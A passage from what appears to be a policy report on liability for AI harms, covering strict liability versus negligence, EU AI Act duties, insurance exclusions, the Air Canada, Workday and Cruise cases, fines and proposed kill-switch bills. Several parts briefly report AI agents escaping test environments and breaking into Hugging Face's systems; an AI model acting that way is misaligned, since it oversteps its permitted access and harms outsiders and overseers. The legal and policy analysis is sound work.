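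The division of fault would have mattered less in the EU. Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. On the same compensatory award, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million and could then have tried to recover part of it from McGee. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, and European awards are usually much smaller. In the dispatch case, a dispatcher's failure to override the ranking wouldn't reduce what the vendor owed the families.

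### The case for strict liability and the case for negligence

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that AI agents will harm outsiders. Under negligence, a company that took reasonable care may owe nothing when its agent harms someone, leaving the injured person to bear the loss.

The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980 how this affects incentives. Both negligence and strict liability can lead a company to take the same precautions, if courts set the standard of care correctly. But only strict liability also makes the company consider how often to do something that is risky even when done carefully. Suppose a developer tests hacking agents and, despite reasonable precautions, each test has a 1% chance of causing €5 million in damage to outsiders, or €50,000 in expected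 damage. If a test is worth €30,000 to the developer, it will run the test under negligence but cancel it under strict liability.

But cancelling that test may be the wrong result. A test that reveals a dangerous ability can also benefit competitors and the public, and the developer's €30,000 doesn't include that benefit. Strict liability could therefore discourage some of the research that makes AI safer. The developer could instead isolate its tests better, as supporters of strict liability want, but only if it can do so at a reasonable price.

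Supporters of strict liability also point out that courts are poorly placed to judge reasonable care in a field where practice changes every few months. The developer knows far more than a judge about possible precautions, so it makes sense to hold it liable for the harm and let it choose which precautions to take. The law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for treating the development of advanced AI as an unusually dangerous activity. He would also allow punitive damages where an incident shows that a company had risked a catastrophe too large for it to cover. Because no company can pay more than it owns, neither rule deters such a catastrophe well by itself.

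One argument for negligence is fairness, since a company that took every reasonable precaution has not wronged the victim, and a developer often can't control what its customers build. Another is that negligence rewards a company for meeting a clear standard, such as testing every update. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it met that standard. Supporters of strict liability can reply that testing still benefits the company because it will have fewer accidents to pay for.

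Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still prove causation. It would have helped Hugging Face a great deal, because the logs showed whose agents broke in and the hard question was whether OpenAI had been careless. It would help the families in the dispatch case much less, because their hardest problem is proving that the patients would otherwise have lived.

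The disagreement is stronger when a developer publishes its model's weights. The developer can't monitor, stop or charge the strangers who run copies of the model. If it had to pay for all the harm they caused, it would probably stop publishing weights, and smaller companies and researchers would lose access to them. But publication can't be undone, so the developer needs a strong reason to think carefully beforehand, and the stranger who caused the harm may be untraceable or bankrupt. Negligence seems the better rule here. A court could ask whether the developer tested the model for serious dangers before publishing it and whether users could easily remove the model's safeguards.

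Critics of wider liability say that it slows innovation. Van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which nobody would call innovative. This is a good answer for plainly unsafe products, but it doesn't address useful products that companies never make because they fear lawsuits. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, found evidence of this problem in medical implants. After the risk of being sued rose sharply for American suppliers of the polymers used in implants, innovation fell substantially among implant makers, but there was no significant effect on patenting in polymers. An AI developer might similarly refuse to supply ambulance services, where it earns little and could face large claims. Unlike the polymer suppliers, who had little influence over the implants, an AI developer can change how every product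 built on its model behaves.

The argument for strict liability is strongest when a developer's own agents harm outsiders who had no contract and no chance to protect themselves, because the developer controlled both the agents and the test. For tools that give wrong answers, product liability already covers much of what strict liability would, without making the vendor pay for every unavoidable error.

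### Proposals in the US Senate

Senators have proposed liability rules of both kinds. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim for defective design and inadequate warnings. It would settle nationwide a question that *Garcia* left to later courts.

The breaches of 2026 led to proposals aimed at agents. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators wants both the makers and the users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability. The senators argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent harm, including cyberattacks by rogue agents. Holding users liable makes sense when they give an agent wide powers and ignore warnings, but it would be unfair to a small business whose agent did something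 that only the developer could have prevented.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes a discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

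A rule about unintended actions would fit the Hugging Face breach closely. It might not cover the dispatch case, because the tool ranked the calls as its owners had asked. The families could argue that nobody intended the wrong order, but on that reading almost every software error would be an unintended action, and the rule would apply to far more than rogue agents. The drafters would need to say which reading they mean.

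## How contracts and insurance divide the cost

The company that pays a victim may recover some of the money from other companies in the supply chain. Contracts often limit how much it can recover, and an insurer may cover the rest. These arrangements also affect victims, because a company that can't pass on a large award may go bankrupt before paying it.

### Contribution, indemnities and caps

When several companies are liable for the same harm, many legal systems let the victim collect the whole award from any one of them. That company can then claim a contribution from the others, which courts usually base on each company's fault and its part in causing the harm. If one company is bankrupt, the others bear its share. Some American states instead limit each defendant to its own share, as Florida did for Tesla in *Benavides*, so the victim loses whatever a bankrupt defendant would have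 paid.

Companies can agree by contract to divide the cost differently than a court would. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse another company for a particular loss. A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can owe the other, and software suppliers often set it at about a year's fees.

A cap doesn't bind victims, who never signed the contract. English law voids terms that restrict a business's liability for death caused by negligence. But in *Thompson v T Lohan* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that this rule protects victims and doesn't stop two businesses from agreeing which one bears the cost. The EU's product liability directive similarly lets a manufacturer waive its claim against a small company that supplied defective software, while the victim can still sue either company.

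A company that wants another to contribute to the cost has to show what the other company did wrong, and confidentiality terms can prevent it from getting the evidence. According to The Future Society, it may then be impossible to trace whether a problem began in the base model, its later training, the integration or the way the deployer used it, so each company can plausibly blame another. A court can order disclosure, but only after somebody has paid for a lawsuit. It would be cheaper to agree in the contract that, after a death, each party will give specified records to an independent expert.

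### Who becomes the provider under Article 25

Contracts have less power over regulatory duties. The text of the EU AI Act on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
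- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, but it must still give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It does not have this duty if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

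The Future Society describes Article 25 as a way to prevent companies from contracting out of responsibility. That is true when a company modifies a system, but the rule on rebranding expressly lets the parties allocate the duties differently. If the ambulance service in the dispatch case put its own name on the tool, it would become the provider unless its contract left that role with the vendor.

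It can be hard to tell when a modification is substantial. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer also uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if it only changes the scoring weights or retrains the tool on recent applications.

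In another of Schnurr's examples, which closely resembles the dispatch case, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends partly on whether the vendor anticipated such changes in its original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The vendor remains the provider either way, but a substantial modification would require a new assessment. Vendors therefore have a reason to describe future updates broadly in the original one.

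Article 25 works less well when the risk comes from several systems together. Schnurr describes a hospital where one tool estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to determine when to raise an alarm on the ward. A routine update to the first tool could make the alarms less reliable even if no one changed the second. General-purpose agents pose a similar problem because they might start doing high-risk work that no operator assigned to them.

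The developer in the dispatch case supplies a model, so a different paragraph of the Act applies. It requires the vendor and the developer to specify in writing what information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The vendor could become the model's provider by modifying the model heavily. The law firm Orrick's guide *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

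None of these rules determines who pays the families. A vendor could meet its duty to specify the developer's help in a written agreement and still accept a contract that makes the developer liable for almost nothing.

### Two cases on suppliers and users

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the company using the AI system had to pay. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral when the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Another page on the airline's website said he couldn't. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

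The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

The decision is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. McCarthy Tétrault's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a law firm's commentary, points out that the airline gave the tribunal no information about the chatbot. The airline might have defended itself by showing that it had trained and tested the chatbot carefully. It also doesn't appear to have relied on any disclaimer in its terms. The question of whether a supplier should share the cost did not arise, and C$650 was too small a sum to justify suing one.

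*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the opposite question, whether people can sue the supplier for decisions that its customers say they made with its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its recruitment platform and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

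Workday argued that US employment discrimination law didn't cover it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin disagreed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and she found that the plaintiff, Mobley, had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. In her view, it made no difference whether the agent used software or had people read CVs.

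Judge Lin tested Workday's argument with a hypothetical in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool don't know this, so they haven't discriminated intentionally. If the law didn't reach the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

The case has since grown, but no court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone:

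- In May 2025, the court provisionally let applicants aged 40 or over join a collective age claim.
- In June 2026, it ruled that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)).
- On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring their claims as a class action, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).
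- On 10 November, Workday opposed that request and asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027 (Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026)).

Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of those who joined. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. If that's right, it is a serious problem for the plaintiffs. But rejection and silence are so common that the comparison may be of little use in judging whether their rates differed.

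The two cases are compatible. A company that uses AI can't avoid liability by blaming the software, and the vendor can sometimes be liable too. The reasoning in *Mobley* depends on the word "agent" in US employment statutes, so it wouldn't directly help the families in the dispatch case.

### What insurers do, and why cover is uncertain

A company usually has to notify its insurer promptly after an incident, often before anyone knows the cause, and can lose its cover if it waits. A liability insurer typically appoints lawyers and pays for the defence, then pays any settlement or award up to the policy's limit. It can then take over the company's claims against others, but any cap on liability that the company agreed to with them also limits what the insurer can recover. Many policies forbid the company to admit liability without the insurer's consent, so an ambulance service should agree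 with its insurer beforehand on what it may tell bereaved families.

A company's insurance can fail to cover deaths caused by a software error, even when the company holds several policies. General liability policies cover injury and property damage but often exclude professional services. Professional liability policies for technology companies cover mistakes in those services but often exclude bodily injury, as do most cyber policies. Many older policies don't mention AI, which leaves the insurer and the company to argue about coverage after the incident.

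In the United States, some insurers now exclude AI explicitly. *Who Pays When It Breaks*, a security newsletter post by reddogsecurity, describes two standard clauses, CG 40 47 and CG 40 48, that insurers have been able to add to general liability policies since January 2026. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, wrote both. CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI, as well as "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only that last category, so it wouldn't affect a claim over a death. The clauses are optional, so a company has to read its own policy to know whether it has one.

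A clause like CG 40 47 would probably cause a dispute in the dispatch case. The vendor could argue that ranking calls isn't generating anything, and the insurer could reply that a language model generated the ranking.

Insurers have two good reasons to be cautious. They set premiums from past claims, but there have been few AI claims so far. A single AI fault can also cause losses for many customers at once. Most car accidents are independent, so an insurer can predict roughly what a year's accidents will cost. If one model update caused €6 million in losses at each of 20 ambulance services, an insurer that covered them all would owe €120 million for the same nine days.

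Some specialist insurance for AI is already available, so the newsletter's claim that AI liability cover "barely exists yet" is somewhat too strong. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims and losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected, such as a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company links insurance for AI agents to tests against its own standard.

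Insurance against a fall in a tool's performance would be useful if an update raised the share of badly ranked cardiac calls from 2% to 45%. It would probably not help with a fault that affected one call in 10,000, because such a fault could kill someone while hardly changing the tool's average accuracy.

### The dispatch case with a €6 million award

Suppose a court awards the families €6 million and holds the ambulance service and the vendor each liable for the whole amount. The court divides the fault between them, with 70% on the vendor and 30% on the service. Their contract caps what the vendor can owe the service at €1 million. The service has an insurance policy large enough to cover the award, but the policy excludes harm caused by AI. The vendor has no insurance, and the families don't sue the developer.

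| What happens (amounts in € million) | Service bears | Vendor bears | Insurer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two companies pay according to fault | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| The service pays the families, and the cap and the exclusion apply | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| The service pays, and the cap applies but the policy has no exclusion | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| The vendor pays and recovers the service's share | 1.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
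| The vendor goes bankrupt after paying 2, and the service pays the rest | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The families receive €6 million in every row, but only because the ambulance service can pay. If they could sue only the vendor, its bankruptcy would cost them €4 million. In the second row, the vendor is mostly at fault but bears a sixth of the cost. If the service is public, taxpayers bear the other €5 million.

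The cap also weakens the vendor's reason to test. Suppose again that an update has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault and that a test costs €25,000. If such a fault led to this award, the expected loss would be €120,000, far more than the cost of the test. But if the vendor expects the families to sue the service, the cap limits the vendor's expected loss to 2% of €1 million, or €20,000. Skipping the test would then save the vendor money, at least until its customers found out.

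The ambulance service could reduce its exposure by refusing to let the liability cap apply to deaths and injuries. A small vendor might be unable to pay such claims, so the service should also require it to carry insurance without an AI exclusion. If no insurer will sell such a policy at a reasonable price, the tool's risks may be high or hard to estimate.

### Compulsory insurance and compensation funds

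A law could require vendors of tools like this one to carry insurance, as most countries require of drivers. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, and insurers could demand tests before agreeing to cover a tool. But the law would work only if insurers were willing to sell the policies, and a requirement that few vendors could meet would amount to a ban.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay the victim first when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. With a similar rule, the families would not have to work out which company to sue, but they would still have to prove that the ranking caused the deaths.

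People who worry about much larger AI disasters usually compare them with nuclear accidents. Under the main international treaties on nuclear liability, the plant's operator is liable regardless of fault, and victims can't normally sue its suppliers. The operator must carry insurance, and its liability usually has a cap. In the United States, operators carry about $500 million of insurance for each large site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to about $16 billion.

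The comparison has limits. One licensed operator controls a nuclear plant, whereas three organisations each control part of the dispatch tool. Making the developer alone liable would give the vendor less reason to test, while shifting all liability to the ambulance service would burden the party that knows least about the model. A shared pool also needs stable membership, which would be hard to maintain for models that anyone can download.

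The nuclear system also provided too little money for its worst recent accident, at Fukushima in 2011. Japanese law had required operators to arrange ¥120 billion of cover for each large plant. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than 80 times as much, and the operator has relied on money advanced through a state-backed body. The state would probably also end up paying for an AI catastrophe on that scale, whatever insurance the law required.

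A compensation fund would be most useful when victims can't identify anyone to sue. In Britain, motor insurers pay for a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. AI developers could similarly pay into a fund for people harmed by agents whose operator nobody can trace, or by altered copies of a published model. Victims would still need evidence that an AI system was involved. The fund should be able to reclaim its payments from any operator that investigators later identify. Otherwise, developers that made their agents easy to trace would face lawsuits, while the fund covered the harm caused by other developers' agents.

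## Regulators' orders, fines and criminal charges

Victims usually have to ask for compensation, but regulators and prosecutors act for the public, so they can step in even if nobody sues. They can fine a company, suspend its permit, order it to correct or withdraw a system, or bring criminal charges.

### Orders to correct or withdraw a system

In the EU, national market surveillance authorities hold most of the power to stop a dangerous system. The European Commission's online copy of *Article 79* sets out the procedure. An authority with good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether it complies with the AI Act. If it doesn't, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the system out of use by existing customers. If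 the company does too little, the authority can ban the system in its own country.

Article 82 also requires an authority to order measures against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. This could matter in the dispatch case, because a vendor can have all its documents in order and still sell a tool that ranks cardiac calls too low. Until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, however, an authority has few requirements to check such a tool against.

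The 2026 amendments make the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The text published by the European Union lets the office inspect and seal business premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep its records. A national authority still supervises the dispatch tool because the vendor and the model's developer are separate companies. If the developer had built the tool itself, the AI Office would probably supervise it, unless the tool counted as a medical device.

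Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce the model's risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission describes technical dialogue with developers as "a first tool of choice". Starting with dialogue is reasonable in a dispute about documentation, but it would be too slow if a faulty update were delaying ambulances.

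The penalty sections of the three American state laws provide for payments but not for withdrawing a model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* comes closest to requiring a permit. From 1 January 2027, it prohibits a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement lists owners, offices and contacts, so filing it is registration and involves no safety check.

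### Maximum fines

RGPD's *Article 99* and the European Commission's *Article 101* give the EU's maximum fines. The American figures come from Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15*, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* and the Illinois act.

| Law | Who can seek or impose the fine | Maximum | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned practices | National authorities or courts; AI Office for the systems it supervises | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | August 2025; newest bans, 2 December 2026 |
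| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The same | €15 million or 3%; €7.5 million or 1% for misleading replies to an authority | 2 December 2027 for standalone systems; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
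| Illinois, SB 315 | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; audit and framework duties, 2028 |

The EU maximum is the higher of the two amounts for large companies, and the lower for small companies that break the high-risk rules. If the vendor in the dispatch case is a small company with a turnover of €20 million, it could be fined at most €600,000. A model developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

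The AI Office can also charge the companies it supervises a daily penalty of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover until they obey an order. New York and Illinois let a state agency charge $1,000 a day, but only for a missing or false disclosure statement.

A $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion a year. Legislators deliberately set the limits this low. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its limits from $10 million and $30 million, and a California State Assembly analysis shows that SB 53 also began with a $10 million limit. At the current level, a developer has more to fear from a lawsuit's publicity than from the penalty.

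### What the fines punish

None of these laws makes causing harm an offence in itself. In the EU, a company can be fined only if it has broken a rule. The size of the fine then depends partly on the harm, whether the company was careless, whether it reported the breach itself and what it did to help the people affected.

The state laws penalise large developers for failing to publish or send required documents, making false statements about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident, or breaking their own safety frameworks. Illinois also penalises them for skipping the audit. A developer that met these requirements, including reporting on time, would owe no penalty under these laws even if its model contributed to 60 deaths, though victims could still sue it.

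New York has made it harder for developers to avoid a penalty by putting off a formal decision that an incident has occurred. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the reporting period also starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

The EU rules are less consistent about failures to report. The list of duties that carry the 3% fine includes a deployer's duties under Article 26 but not a provider's duty to report under Article 73. An ambulance service that failed to tell the vendor about a death would clearly be covered, but a vendor that failed to tell the authority might not be. National law can fill this gap, because the amended Act requires countries to set penalties for any infringement. The amendments also expressly let the AI Office fine the companies it supervises for breaking provisions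 outside the list.

Similarly, the 1% fine covers misleading information given "in reply to a request", so it may not apply to a misleading first report that the authority never asked for.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which ran over her and stopped. The taxi's software didn't detect that she was underneath, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

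*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, describes what Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. On a video call the morning after the crash, Cruise employees described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed a written report that left out the dragging, although the report had to cover events after the crash as well as before it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct the omission, even in another report 10 days after the crash.

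California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, also met Cruise on 3 October. The DMV later said Cruise had shown it only the footage up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials that day. The firm criticised Cruise's "us versus them" attitude toward regulators but did not find that employees had intended to deceive them.

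On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days later and then recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it dismissed nine executives and cut about a quarter of its staff.

| Date | Authority | Sanction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of driverless permits | Unsafe vehicles and misrepresented safety information |
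| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Incomplete information |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | False record in a federal investigation |

*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024) notes that the NHTSA fine was also for failing to disclose the dragging. The criminal case ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but don't pursue it if the company meets certain conditions. Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It had to cooperate, run a safety compliance programme and report on it every year for three years. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for its internal investigation and the departure of the employees responsible. They announced no charges against individuals.

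Cruise never resumed driverless service. In December 2024, GM stopped funding its robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

### Whether the harm or the lack of candour cost more

Cruise's fines totalled about $2.1 million, all for what it had told regulators or left out. No authority fined it for the injury. Cruise also settled with the injured woman, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million, which is roughly four to six times the total fines.

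The suspension cost far more than either. The reason for it is harder to identify, because the DMV cited both the safety of the cars and the misrepresentation. The DMV let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the crash and suspended it only after learning about the dragging. It may have acted because it now knew of a dangerous fault, because it felt misled, or both. A completely honest company might also have lost its permit for a time, as Uber lost permission to test in Arizona after the death in Tempe.

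Still, the lack of candour probably cost Cruise more overall. The company had a software repair ready within weeks, but it couldn't restore regulators' trust that quickly. Cruise was already losing a great deal of money, however, so GM's whole $10 billion shouldn't be attributed to one bad report.

The case also shows that suspending a permit can be much more powerful than imposing a fine. The $500,000 fine was trivial for GM, but the suspension immediately stopped Cruise's business in its main market, and Cruise had to persuade the state to let it resume. Developers of general-purpose models hold no such permit, so regulators have nothing comparable to suspend.

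### What a prosecutor must prove

Criminal negligence requires more than the carelessness that would make someone liable in a civil case. In many American states, a prosecutor must show that the defendant failed to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that this failure was a gross departure from reasonable care. Recklessness means knowing about such a risk and ignoring it.

For a homicide charge, the prosecutor must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the conduct caused the death. In the dispatch case, the charge would almost certainly fail if there were only a 20% chance that the delay caused a particular death. Some offences, such as exposing the public to risk under British safety law, don't require proof that anyone died as a result.

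English law can also protect a person who never looked for the danger. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes properly, and the boy later died of a condition that a proper examination would have revealed. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction because the risk of death had to be obvious from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had done her job. A manager at the vendor who skipped the tests could make the same argument, but in a civil negligence claim the skipped tests would be the families' best evidence.

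Countries also differ on when a company is guilty. Under US federal law, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, guilt depends on whether a gross failure in how the company managed its activities caused a death, and whether senior managers played a substantial part in that failure. The Act suits cases in which many people contributed to a death, because no single person has to be guilty. But it largely exempts ambulance services for how they respond to emergencies, including the order in which they treat patients, so the vendor would be the more likely defendant.

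An AI system's unpredictability helps the defence if the fault was rare and reasonable tests would have missed it, since nobody ignored an obvious risk. It can also help the prosecution, if the company knew that the system was unpredictable and still ran it without monitoring or a way to stop it. Each public incident weakens the defence a little, and after the summer of 2026 a developer can hardly claim that it never considered that an agent might leave a test environment.

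Intent is a bigger obstacle to prosecution when an AI agent breaks into a computer. American hacking law generally requires intentional access without permission, and nobody at OpenAI told its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Merken and Scarcella report that federal prosecutors could argue, under existing fraud, securities and computer crime laws, that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. Such a case would be hard to prove for an offence that requires intentional access, unless staff saw what the agents were doing and let them continue.

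A company can't defend a false report by arguing that its AI system was unpredictable. The Cruise prosecutors needed to show only what employees knew and what they wrote, which is much easier to prove than why the software had failed to detect the woman.

### Whether senior managers should be personally liable

The main argument for personal liability is that shareholders pay a company's fines, while managers who cut the testing budget may keep their jobs and bonuses. A manager who could go to prison has a stronger reason to ask whether an update was tested. Holding managers liable would also be fairer than charging only the person nearest the accident, as prosecutors did after the Uber crash.

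In a few fields, American law already allows executives to be held criminally responsible for their companies' violations. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 over rats in a food warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem, not that he had caused it himself.

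Applying the same rule to AI would be harder. A manager can have a warehouse cleaned, but may be unable to find a fault that affects one emergency call in 10,000. Capable people might refuse safety jobs that carry a risk of prison, and companies might give the job title to someone with little power. Fear of prosecution could also make staff less willing to talk to investigators, or encourage managers to avoid learning about problems.

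These objections are strong against punishing managers for every serious failure, but weak where a manager knowingly approves a false report or ignores a specific warning they had the power to act on. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has a similarly narrow rule on information. A senior manager named in a company's reply to the regulator can face up to two years in prison for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent certain information offences. An AI law could start with a rule like this, since managers can control whether they report honestly even when they can't control the system's behaviour.

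### Bills that would let the US government stop a model

Several federal bills from 2026 would create powers that the state laws lack. None is law as of early December.

- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the Commerce Department issue emergency orders suspending the deployment of a model, according to Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*. Its sponsors have since revised it.
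- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against systems that might cause catastrophic harm, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) explains.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Transformer reports that this bill, the revised FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act discussion draft would all let the government block dangerous models.

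A power to suspend deployment might not have covered the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face breach. A duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism fits that case better, though the mechanism couldn't shut down copies of a model whose weights have been published. Neither suits the dispatch case, where ordering one faulty tool out of use would make more sense than suspending a model that thousands of other products may depend on.

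The administration has already influenced releases without any of these bills. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says OpenAI limited a launch to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6. In August, senators asked which legal powers the administration intended to use for such restrictions, and whether they included export controls (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). An informal request can work quickly, but a company that depends on government goodwill may be unable to refuse it, and a court may have no formal decision to review. A statute could specify who may stop a model, on what evidence and for how long.

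## How governments respond when one company cannot cope

An order to suspend a model works only if the company that receives it can still stop the harm. An AI incident becomes a public emergency when ending it takes powers or resources that the companies involved don't have. In the dispatch case, a single ambulance service can switch off the ranking and borrow crews from its neighbours until its dispatchers catch up. If 20 neighbouring services use the same tool, they all slow down on the same day and none has crews to lend. The vendor may repair the tool by morning, but until then the government may have to send army ambulances, ask the public to keep emergency lines free, and warn services that haven't noticed the fault.

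A government may also have to step in when nobody knows who operates a harmful agent, when the responsible company refuses to act or has gone bankrupt, or when copies of a model are running beyond any company's control.

### What a state needs in advance

Ministries can lose the first hours deciding who is in charge. The health ministry might claim the dispatch case because patients are dying, the cybersecurity agency because the fault is in software, and the AI regulator because the fault comes from a model. Or each might wait for the others. A government can avoid this by naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis. The health ministry is the natural choice for the dispatch case because it can find extra crews.

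The lead institution needs an escalation threshold that works before anyone knows the cause. The criteria that Gomez and colleagues tested start with whether AI was a causal factor, which staff may be unable to determine on the first day. A more usable rule would trigger an alert to the ministry when three services report the same unexplained failure, or when an operator can't stop one within an hour. Such a rule will produce false alarms, so the first response should take little effort, such as a conference call.

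Officials also need technical advice from people who don't work for the developer. The developer knows its model best, but it has an interest in showing that its update was harmless. To act on the advice, officials need legal power to demand logs, order a tool to be taken out of use or make a cloud company disconnect a customer. And they need contacts at developers, cloud companies and foreign agencies who will answer at any hour.

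### Arrangements in the United States

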